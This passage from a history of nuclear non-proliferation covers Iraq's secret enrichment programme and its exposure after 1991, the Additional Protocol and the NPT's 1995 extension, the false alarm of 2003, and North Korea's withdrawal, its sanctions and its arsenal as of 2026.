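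Iraq had turned to enrichment after June 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that was about to start up. Whether Iraq meant to make plutonium for bombs there is still unclear. The physicist David Albright, who took part in the inspections, reports that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the enrichment programme, told inspectors it could not have gone ahead without the attack. Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) reports that Iraq says it formally decided to build weapons in 1988 and wanted the first by the summer of 1991.

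Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and Iraq wanted uranium with 93%. The two main isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit the tiny difference in their mass or in the light they absorb. Iraq worked on five methods:

- Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms turn more sharply and land in a separate collector.
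- Gas centrifuges spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall.
- Gaseous diffusion pushes the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often.
- Chemical enrichment uses a small difference in how the isotopes divide between two liquids.
- Laser enrichment uses light that excites only one isotope.

Iraq relied most on the electromagnetic method, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as wasteful. Much of the technology was described in the open literature, and the main equipment was not on any export control list. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for its magnets from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. Davis and Kay regard the failure to consider this method as a major error by the IAEA, the intelligence agencies and independent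 experts.

The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and Iraq was building a copy at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had room for 70 large separators. When the bombing began in January 1991, eight were running and 17 were in assembly. By Iraq's account, the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, and less than a gram above 10%. If the full plant had worked as designed, it could have made 15 to 30 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. That assumes about 15 kg per bomb, less than the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

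Iraq had also bought help from German experts and centrifuge designs like those of the European company Urenco. It was still a few years from a working plant.

### How close Iraq came

Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb range from 1991 to the late 1990s. American analysts made the oldest estimate, the late 1990s, in November 1990. It is quoted in the *Case Study* of the WMD Commission, which the US president appointed after the 2003 invasion.

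| Source | What Iraq would have had | When |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, November 1990, quoted by the WMD Commission | A weapon | Late 1990s |
| Albright | One device made from reactor fuel | Mid-1991 to the end of 1991 |
| Albright | A first 15 kg from Tarmiya, fed with low-enriched uranium | 1992 at the earliest |
| Albright | A first 15 kg from Tarmiya, fed with natural uranium | 1993 or later |
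| Davis and Kay | Enough material for a bomb | 18 to 30 months after the programme stopped |

Davis and Kay's estimate, counted from the start of the bombing, falls between mid-1992 and mid-1993, which agrees with Albright's dates for Tarmiya. All these dates assume that the separators would have worked, which Albright doubted, so they are probably too early for home-made uranium.

The 1991 date refers to a different plan. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to build a bomb within six months from the highly enriched research reactor fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding. The scientists were several months behind when the bombing stopped them, and a warhead small enough for a missile would have taken much longer. This was an attempt at diversion in the strict sense, because the fuel was declared and inspectors regularly counted it. They would have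 noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but they came only twice a year, so Iraq could have had the six months it planned on. Outsiders learned of the plan only in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. By then the IAEA had accounted for all the fuel and removed it from Iraq, as the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, later noted.

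### A punishment that came before the finding

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material, along with the equipment for making it, and let inspectors destroy or remove it. The Council gave this job to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, and bypassed the agency's Board. Findlay explains that Washington feared obstruction from Iraq, which sat on the Board, and from its friends there. The Council also gave the inspectors powers that no safeguards agreement contained, including access to any site and the right to stop vehicles from leaving it.

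Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no nuclear material usable in weapons. The first team arrived in mid-May and found buildings that the Iraqis had stripped and, in places, wrecked further after the bombing. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for one. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' photographs, a defector described a huge electromagnetic programme, and satellite images showed Iraqis digging up large iron discs and driving them around the country.

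On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp near Fallujah. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others raced round the camp and photographed nearly a hundred lorries loaded with magnet parts. Iraqi security men shot at them and searched them, but they kept the film. On 7 July, with the Council threatening tougher measures, Iraq admitted to enrichment by three methods. That month it also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and about six grams of secretly separated plutonium.

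The Board made its first finding of noncompliance on 18 July 1991. Thirty-one states voted in favour, Iraq voted against, and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council, which had been handling the case since April.

Iraq still denied having worked on the bomb itself. In September an inspection team found the programme's papers in two Baghdad buildings. They included calculations for an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze the core. Iraqi forces then held the team in a car park for four days. Iraq admitted the weapons research in October.

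Inspectors had most of the programme destroyed by November 1992. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on IAEA reports, lists more than 50,000 square metres of floor space, 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys destroyed. The last weapon-usable fuel left the country in February 1994. A second resolution, in October 1991, set up long-term monitoring and a system for flagging sales to Iraq of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Security Council kept the trade embargo it had imposed over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and resolution 687 tied much of it to disarmament.

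This was targeted response at its strongest, since Iraq lost its whole nuclear programme and most of its foreign trade while every other party went on as before. But the steps came in the wrong order. The war came first, then the Security Council's assumption that Iraq had cheated, then inspections, then the finding of noncompliance. The coalition had also fought to free Kuwait, and the secret programme on its own had drawn no penalty in ten years. A government considering cheating in 1991 could conclude that being caught after losing a war was ruinous, but it learned rather little about what would happen to a cheater that had not invaded a neighbour.

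The Iraqi case also had no agreed ending. In 1997 Blix informally suggested to Council members that they could declare Iraq's nuclear disarmament complete. According to Findlay, the United States resisted this because it would help Iraq argue for an end to sanctions, although open questions about chemical, biological and missile programmes would have kept sanctions in place anyway. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A penalty meant to bring a violator back into compliance works less well if compliance won't end it.

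### The other members tighten the rules

The other parties repaired the inspections rather than dismissing clean inspection reports as worthless and providing for their own security. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. It also called on states to hand over the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they had waited until shortly before nuclear material arrived.

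A larger reform, Programme 93+2, began in 1993, and the IAEA hoped to finish it in two years, before the conference that would decide the treaty's future. The first half consisted of measures the IAEA could take under existing agreements, such as wiping surfaces at declared plants to check for traces of unreported work. The second half needed new legal authority, and the Board did not approve it until May 1997, as the model for the Additional Protocol.

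A state that accepts the protocol agrees to several things beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement:

- It reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research even if no nuclear material is involved.
- It reports the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.
- It lets inspectors into any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice but with only two hours' notice if they are already there.
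- It gives them access to other places when they have a question to settle, and lets them take environmental samples.
- It issues inspectors with visas valid for at least a year, so that it cannot delay them at the border, as NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains.

The protocol's list of equipment whose manufacture a state must report covers all five enrichment methods that Iraq tried. Inspectors could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha and taken swabs. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, because a determined cheat would not have declared it and the IAEA would first have needed a reason to ask about it. The protocol forces a cheat to tell more lies, and a purchase record, satellite picture or sample can contradict each one.

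The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, at the end of 2024 it was in force, alongside a full safeguards agreement, in 137 states without nuclear weapons. Another 47, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, had only the older agreement. (The five nuclear-weapon states and India have their own versions of the protocol.) Nuclear Engineering International reports that for 75 of the 137, the IAEA was able to conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, including any that the state might have failed to declare. UNIDIR notes that none of the eight states whose breaches reached the Board had a protocol in force at the time. The protocol may deter cheating, or it may only be that states with something to hide don't accept it. Iraq's own protocol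 took effect in 2012.

Export controls also needed repair. Iraq had bought machine tools, furnaces, special steel and carbon-fibre parts from companies in several Western countries. Many of these goods had ordinary industrial uses, although some came with fittings useful only for centrifuges. In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not held a full meeting between 1978 and 1991, agreed on a second control list for equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. Its members also agreed to make no new sales of nuclear plants or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. The old rule had required safeguards only on the item sold.

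Law-abiding states therefore accepted more paperwork, more visits and stricter trade rules because another state had cheated, the opposite of what the unravelling argument implies. It helped that they could see exactly which gap Iraq had used. The programme had gone undiscovered for a decade because nobody had looked in the other buildings, and this suggested a remedy.

### New members and a permanent treaty

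The treaty also grew, from about 140 parties in 1990 to 178 by the spring of 1995. South Africa joined on 10 July 1991, eight days before the finding against Iraq. President F. W. de Klerk revealed only in March 1993 that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. China joined in March 1992 and France that August, so all five recognised nuclear powers were now parties. Russia took over the Soviet Union's membership, and the other 14 former Soviet republics joined between September 1991 and January 1995. Three of them, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, had Soviet warheads on their territory and agreed to send them to Russia. Algeria and Argentina, whose nuclear work had worried Washington, joined in early 1995.

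This happened mostly for reasons unrelated to Iraq. The Cold War and apartheid were ending, and Ukraine received money and security assurances for giving up its warheads. But if Iraq's cheating had made membership look pointless, some of these governments would have had good reason to hesitate, and South Africa and Ukraine had a lot to lose by joining.

The hardest test of members' confidence came in New York in April and May 1995, when they had to decide whether to make the treaty permanent. Many non-nuclear-weapon states disliked the idea, because they could then no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear powers did not disarm. The United States and its allies lobbied hard and collected signatures from more than half the parties. The conference then adopted indefinite extension without a vote, as part of a package with three other elements:

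- a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings before each five-yearly conference;
- a set of principles and objectives, among them a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals;
- a resolution calling for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which Arab states wanted because Israel was outside the treaty.

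A few weeks earlier, the five had also promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, with some exceptions. Countries concluded a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The talks on fissile material have made no progress, and there is no Middle East zone. Parties have complained about these promises at most review conferences since.

The best available evidence of how much Iraq's cheating had hurt the treaty is the parties' decision in 1995 to make their commitment permanent. They could have reduced that commitment without anyone having to withdraw. They knew about Iraq, and North Korea had spent the previous two years threatening to leave. However, pressure from Washington and the promises in the package account for some of the decision, and a government that signs under pressure may not feel strongly bound.

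### The false alarm of 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy strong aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies believed were for centrifuges. A month later the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and sent the inspectors back.

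According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the inspectors carried out 237 inspections at some 148 locations, 27 of them new, between late November and 17 March. They entered more than 1,600 buildings, took air and water samples, drove radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres and interviewed scientists. Iraq let them in everywhere without delay. They found no evidence of a revived programme. The tubes appeared to be for rockets, as Iraq said. Documents that several governments had passed on about a purchase of uranium from Niger turned out to be forgeries. The IAEA said it had not had time to finish its assessment. UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reported that the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had told the Council in January that he could give credible assurance "within the next few months".

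He did not get the months he had asked for. On 7 March, according to the United Nations (2003), France, Russia and China spoke against authorising force, while the United States and Britain argued that Iraq had cooperated only because of the troops on its borders. The American and British argument was partly true, and Blix, who by then led the inspectors for chemical, biological and missile work, also thought that outside pressure had helped. The invasion began on 20 March without a resolution expressly authorising it.

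More than 1,200 American and British specialists then searched the country as the Iraq Survey Group. They concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The WMD Commission called the main judgments of the 2002 estimate "all wrong".

The error of 2002 came partly from the surprise of 1991, when analysts who had expected Iraq to have a bomb in the late 1990s discovered that it had been much closer. They resolved not to be fooled again. After that, the Commission found, some of them treated evidence against a programme as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding it. Analysts who expect concealment learn little from an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has a secret programme. If inspectors would find traces of a real programme seven times out of ten, a search that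 finds nothing should lower that figure to about 55%. If the analyst thinks Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would find traces only one time in ten, the same search lowers it only to 78%.

This is awkward for the treaty, since the IAEA depends on governments' tips to find hidden plants. Before the war it repeatedly asked for usable information but received only a little, towards the end. After the war, any accused state could say that the evidence against it was fabricated. When Western governments produced documents about Iranian weapons research a few years later, Iran dismissed them as forgeries, and after the Niger papers other governments could not rule that out without checking. The inspectors' reputation improved, and the IAEA and ElBaradei won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005.

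### Why the wrong punishment did not drive others out

No party withdrew from the treaty because of the invasion, although a wrong punishment ought to weaken a targeted response. A penalty deters only if obeying the rules is a way to avoid it. Let q be the chance that a cheater suffers the penalty F, and e the chance that a law-abiding party suffers it by mistake. As before, cheating is worth d a year, restraint is worth c, and δ discounts the future. Restraint then pays if

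F ≥ (d − c) / (δ(q − e)).

With d = 2c, δ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the penalty must be at least about 1.2c a year if e is 1%, and at least about 1.75c if e is 30%. If an innocent party is as likely to be penalized as a guilty one, no penalty deters cheating.

For most parties, e barely moved in 2003. Iraq had already cheated, had fought two of its neighbours and had spent twelve years under UN orders to disarm. Countries such as Sweden and Indonesia had no reason to think they would be invaded next. The few governments with reason to worry were on bad terms with Washington, and leaving the treaty would have been dangerous for them, because a state that gives notice of withdrawal in effect announces an interest in the bomb. A worried government does better to stay in and either cheat quietly or, as Libya did that December, give up whatever might attract attention.

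The invasion also left the treaty's procedures looking sound. The IAEA had reported that it could find no programme, the Security Council had not endorsed the war, and the mistake was made by a few governments acting outside both bodies. If the IAEA's Board had declared Iraq guilty because of the aluminium tubes, other members would have had more reason to ask whether they could trust the inspectors to judge them.

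Perhaps most important, the alarm in 2003 was false, so Iraq's neighbours had no new nuclear threat to fear. States leave a treaty like this one mainly to protect themselves. Iraq's neighbours had no such reason to leave in 1991 either, because the war and the inspections had removed the danger by the time they learned how large it had been. Neither episode tested what they would have done if Iraq had kept its programme.

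Counting withdrawals can also miss damage. Iran began secret work on centrifuges in 1985, during its war with Iraq, and continued through the 1990s, even after Iraq's defeat, while remaining a party to the treaty. North Korea was the only state to announce its withdrawal around this time. It did so in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, in a dispute that went back to its first inspections in 1992.

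## North Korea, 1992 to the present: one state leaves and its neighbours stay

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty required it to conclude a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but North Korea took more than six years. Findlay counts the delay as a breach of the treaty in itself, although nobody had the authority to rule on it. Most governments assumed that North Korea was hiding something, so the inspectors who arrived in May 1992 were wary, as they had not been in Iraq.

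Unlike Iraq, which lost its nuclear programme before it could build a bomb, North Korea kept its programme, announced that it was leaving the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Its neighbours South Korea and Japan, both rich industrial countries, could have done the same.

### What the plutonium samples showed

North Korea handed over its declaration on 4 May 1992. According to a 1993 IAEA statement by Blix, the declaration listed the Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea's name for a nearly finished reprocessing plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korean officials told him that they had separated a few grams of plutonium in the 1970s and, in 1990, a little more from a 5-megawatt reactor's damaged fuel rods. A United Nations account says they showed the inspectors less than 100 grams, which they said was all they had and came from a single run of the plant.

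The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from separating it. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and the proportions depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Chemical separation does not change them, so plutonium and waste from the same run must have the same proportions. The IAEA found that the samples did not match, so some of the waste had come from separating plutonium that North Korea had not declared.

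Analysts could also use the samples to date the reprocessing. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. The ratio of americium-241 atoms to remaining plutonium-241 atoms reaches about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, samples taken in mid-1992 should all have shown about 10%. Traces that inspectors wiped off the equipment had several different ages, and analysts dated the reprocessing runs to 1989, 1990 and 1991.

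This proved the declaration was false, but the missing plutonium could have been a few grams or several kilograms. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. The total volume and composition of the waste would have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Satellite pictures showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, and the IAEA asked to see them.

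### The refused inspection

Blix first gave North Korea several chances to correct its declaration. In Findlay's account, Blix telephoned his chief inspector at Yongbyon and told him to ask the North Koreans to declare the two sites. In December he proposed informal "visits" to avoid the term "special inspection". One charitable explanation for the discrepancies was that North Korea, as an isolated country, did not understand the rules.

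North Korea refused, and Blix took the matter to a closed meeting of the Board on 22 February 1993. The United States supplied satellite pictures of a trench running from the reprocessing plant to an underground tank, the first American intelligence to go to the Board. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fakes. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed ordering a special inspection, but the Board adopted its resolution unanimously four days later.

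On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, blaming American military exercises with South Korea and what it called the IAEA's partiality. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance by 28 votes to two, with China and Libya against and four states abstaining, and reported it to the Security Council. This was less than a year after the safeguards agreement took effect. Findlay considers North Korea's the first case to even roughly follow the Statute's procedure.

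China would not support sanctions, and the Council's resolution in May only called on North Korea to reconsider. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States. WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service, reported at the time that Western lawyers thought North Korea had never left the treaty and still had to accept full inspections, while North Korea held that it had left and had only put the effect on hold while it talked to Washington.

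In a statement that the United Nations (1994) circulated, North Korea claimed a "unique NPT status" under which it owed the IAEA only enough access to show that it had diverted no nuclear material since February 1993. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement remained fully in force, and it refused to let the scope of its inspections depend on North Korea's talks with the United States.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors select and measure the rods. Those measurements would have shown whether North Korea had secretly removed and replaced an earlier load. In June the Board found that North Korea was widening its noncompliance. The United States drafted sanctions and reviewed plans to bomb Yongbyon. Then the former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme.

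### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. Its main terms were these:

- North Korea would freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant, and eventually dismantle them, while the IAEA monitored the freeze.
- It would remain a party to the NPT.
- The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bomb plutonium, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003.
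- Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.
- North Korea would come back into full compliance with its safeguards agreement when a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before it received the key nuclear components.
- The two governments would move towards normal relations, and the United States would give a formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

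The freeze halted work on a 50-megawatt reactor that North Korea was due to finish in 1995. It could have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. In exchange, the United States let North Korea postpone its inspections for years, even though the Board had just found it in breach. South Korea and Japan, the two countries most exposed to a North Korean bomb, agreed to pay for most of the new reactors promised to North Korea.

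For a targeted response to work, a cheater has to suffer a penalty F that outweighs its gain. North Korea's F was negative for eight years, because it was receiving oil and a construction project. No other government is known to have started a weapons programme in the hope of a similar deal, although one would expect other parties to have noticed this one. Few could have hoped for such an offer, because North Korea had a working plutonium reactor and an army within artillery range of Seoul.

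The deal also left uranium enrichment uninspected. Construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on enrichment. Whether the North Koreans admitted it at that meeting is still in dispute, and American intelligence agencies later became less sure how far the work had progressed. The agencies were right that the work existed, and in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

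The consortium building the reactors stopped its oil deliveries in November 2002. In December North Korea said it would restart its reactor, removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT, and in February it restarted the reactor.

### A withdrawal on one day's notice

North Korea said that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, reasoning that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. Other governments objected that a suspended notice lapses and that a new one needed the full period, and some doubted that North Korea had notified every party, as Article X requires. Several also argued that a state in breach of its obligations should not be able to escape them by leaving.

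The objection about timing weakened after 10 April 2003, when the full three months' notice had passed anyway. By then the Board had declared North Korea "further in non-compliance", said that its safeguards agreement was still binding, and reported it to the Council again. But the agreement lasts only as long as North Korea is a party to the treaty, so the claim that it was still binding depended on whether the withdrawal had taken effect. The Council met on 9 April and took no action.

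The other parties have never decided whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At their meeting in the spring of 2003, the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate, which left the country's status open. The ambiguity has suited most governments, because a valid withdrawal would mean that North Korea no longer breaks the treaty by building bombs, and an invalid one would mean that the NPT has a non-nuclear-weapon state with dozens of warheads. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies still includes North Korea among the 191 parties, while North Korea's diplomats in Vienna, in a 2025 statement quoted in The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), described their country as a nuclear weapons state "which exists outside the NPT".

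North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council adopted resolution 1718, its first sanctions on the country over nuclear weapons, 13 years after the Board's first referral. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods and anything useful for nuclear or missile programmes, and froze the assets of people and companies that supported those programmes. It also demanded that North Korea "immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal", which let the Council condemn the exit without ruling on whether it had happened.

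### The loophole, and why it stays open

Article IV lets a party acquire enrichment and reprocessing plants for peaceful use, and Article X lets it leave on three months' notice. A state can therefore build up most of what it needs for a bomb, under inspection and often with foreign help, and then withdraw and use it. Turning separated plutonium into bomb parts takes only weeks, so a well-prepared government could have its material ready soon after its notice expired. North Korea was slower. By its own account, it took until the summer of 2003 to separate the plutonium in the 8,000 fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring since 1994. It tested a device three years later.

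Governments and experts proposed several remedies:

- A panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended in 2004 that any notice of withdrawal should trigger immediate verification of the state's compliance, if necessary on the Security Council's orders.
- France proposed that a state that left should have to give up nuclear material and equipment it had received from abroad as a member, by returning or dismantling them under IAEA control.
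- The European Union argued in 2005 that a state should stay answerable for breaches it had committed before leaving, and that its existing plants should remain under safeguards permanently.
- Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that the Council adopt a standing rule in advance. If a state found in noncompliance gave notice to withdraw, the Council would automatically treat this as a threat to peace, and the state's declared plants would stay under inspection.

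The first obstacle to restricting withdrawal is the treaty itself. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A government that wanted to keep its right to withdraw could decline to ratify.

The parties could instead agree on a common interpretation at a review conference, but those conferences decide by consensus. Many non-aligned states regard withdrawal as a sovereign right, and they resist new duties for themselves while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. The 2010 conference recorded that many states thought a withdrawing party remained responsible for past breaches, but it did not adopt that view itself. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a final document, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons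 amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook.

Resolution 1887 of September 2009 was the closest the Security Council came to the standing rule Goldschmidt wanted. The Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal "without delay", affirmed that a state remains liable for violations committed before it withdrew, and encouraged exporters to include in their contracts a right to reclaim what they had supplied, but it set no automatic consequence for withdrawal. Goldschmidt's rule would have bound all five permanent members in cases they could not foresee, including some involving friendly states.

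Return clauses are the most practical of these remedies, since an exporter can insist on one without needing consensus. They would have done little about North Korea, which built its own plutonium reactor using a published British design. They would matter more for a country that relies on imported reactors and fuel, such as South Korea.

### Sanctions without a referee

North Korea shut its Yongbyon reactor in 2007 and let the IAEA monitor the shutdown, under an agreement reached in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. By April 2009 it had expelled the inspectors again, and none has returned. It held a second nuclear test that May and four more between 2013 and September 2017. It said the last was a hydrogen bomb.

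The Council tightened the sanctions after each test. In 2009 it created a panel of experts, which investigated evasion and publicly named the ships, front companies and banks involved. The resolutions of 2016 and 2017 went much further, banning North Korea's exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capping its oil imports. China and Russia voted for all of them.

That agreement broke down in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed a new resolution, the first time anyone had vetoed sanctions on North Korea. On 28 March 2024 Russia, which by then was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring the sanctions. Thirteen members had voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel's mandate ran out at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team. *Nuclear Arsenal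 of North Korea*, a page on a military reference site, notes that the team has no UN mandate.

The sanctions remain law. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) reminded the IAEA's Board of this and criticised Russian officials for calling North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue", contrary to resolutions Russia had voted for. The Security Council can neither repeal nor tighten the sanctions unless the permanent members agree. It has lost a body whose findings Russia and China had helped to approve, and other governments can more easily ignore a report by eleven of North Korea's critics.

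The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) quotes the American commander in South Korea as saying that Russia is giving North Korea nuclear, space and missile technology in return for its help in Ukraine. If he is right, Russia, one of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, is now assisting a programme it once voted to sanction.

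### The arsenal in 2026

The targeted response failed to stop North Korea. Most estimates now put its arsenal at 50 to 60 warheads. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who put it at around 50, while SIPRI estimates about 60, with enough fissile material for at least 30 more. Davenport (2026) reports in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* that the Federation of American Scientists also estimated about 60 in March 2026. One analyst at South Korea's state defence research institute thinks the number is between 130 and 150, mostly uranium weapons, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. The estimates vary widely because nobody outside the country knows how much uranium its centrifuges have enriched.

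North Korea is expanding its capacity to enrich uranium. The IAEA reported in August 2026 that the country had built a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. It also saw signs that an enlarged plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had started up in January. In November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that workers had just finished the exterior of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

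VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, estimates that the plants can together make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year (cited in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026). That is about 14 of the IAEA's "significant quantities", or perhaps 25 bombs if each needs 15 kg. These figures rest on satellite pictures and on photographs that North Korea chose to publish. In April, Grossi told reporters in Seoul that any increase in output was "not easy to calculate" without visiting the site (Euronews, 2026).

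The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but the penalties were too small and came too late. China, which accounts for the great bulk of North Korea's foreign trade, preferred a nuclear neighbour to a collapsing one and never cut off that trade. Military force would have put Seoul under artillery fire. By October 2006, when the Security Council first imposed sanctions over the programme, North Korea already had a nuclear weapon, and it is harder to persuade a state to give up a weapon than not to build one.

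### Japan after 2002

Japan and South Korea stayed in the treaty, though they should have been the next to leave if a violator's bomb drives its neighbours out. Japan could have built a bomb sooner than South Korea. It operates its own enrichment and reprocessing technology, and at the end of 2023 it held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, more than 1,000 significant quantities, all under safeguards. Another 36 tonnes or so were in Britain and France.

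Japanese politicians began to talk more freely about nuclear weapons. In 2002 the chief cabinet secretary, Yasuo Fukuda, suggested that Japan might one day reconsider its three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country, but he had to back down. A few days after North Korea's 2006 test, the ruling party's policy chief, Shoichi Nakagawa, called for a debate on nuclear weapons, and Foreign Minister Taro Aso defended the idea of such a debate. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had already told parliament that the principles would stand.

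Nine days after the test, before the debate was settled, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was in Tokyo promising that the United States would use the full range of its forces to defend Japan. In a poll that November by the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, about 80% of respondents wanted to keep the non-nuclear principles. Another newspaper, *Sankei Shimbun*, reported an internal government study which found that even a prototype weapon would take three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen. Japan's stored plutonium was reactor-grade, and the country had no nuclear weapons industry to use it.

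Japan's debate over nuclear weapons has since resumed. In 2022 Abe, by then out of office, proposed discussing whether Japan should host American nuclear weapons, and the government refused. In December 2025 a security official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have its own, and the government restated its non-nuclear principles. In November 2025 the Japanese ambassador in Vienna had urged North Korea to comply fully with the NPT (Kaifu 2025, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*).

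### South Korea after 2003

South Korea's debate has gone further. In a joint declaration of 1992, the two Koreas agreed not to have nuclear weapons, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants. The South kept this promise, apart from small undeclared experiments that came to light in 2004, but the North kept none of it. After the North's 2006 nuclear test, the South's main conservative party wanted the United States to bring back the nuclear weapons it had withdrawn in 1991. The United States instead agreed to include the term "extended deterrence" in the two defence ministers' annual statement. The term means that the United States would use its own nuclear forces to deter attacks on an ally.

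In April 2013, two months after North Korea's third nuclear test, Chung Mong-joon, a leading conservative member of South Korea's parliament, proposed leaving the treaty under Article X. He argued that a neighbour's bomb was the kind of extraordinary event the clause was meant for. He suggested that South Korea match the North's programme step by step and stop if the North stopped. No South Korean government took up the proposal. After the sixth test, in September 2017, President Moon Jae-in rejected both a national bomb and the return of American nuclear weapons.

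President Yoon Suk Yeol came closest to breaking with South Korea's non-nuclear policy. On 11 January 2023 he said that if the threat grew worse, South Korea might have to host American nuclear weapons or acquire its own. Three months later he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which was close to an open trade. The United States promised to consult South Korea on nuclear planning through a new Nuclear Consultative Group and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

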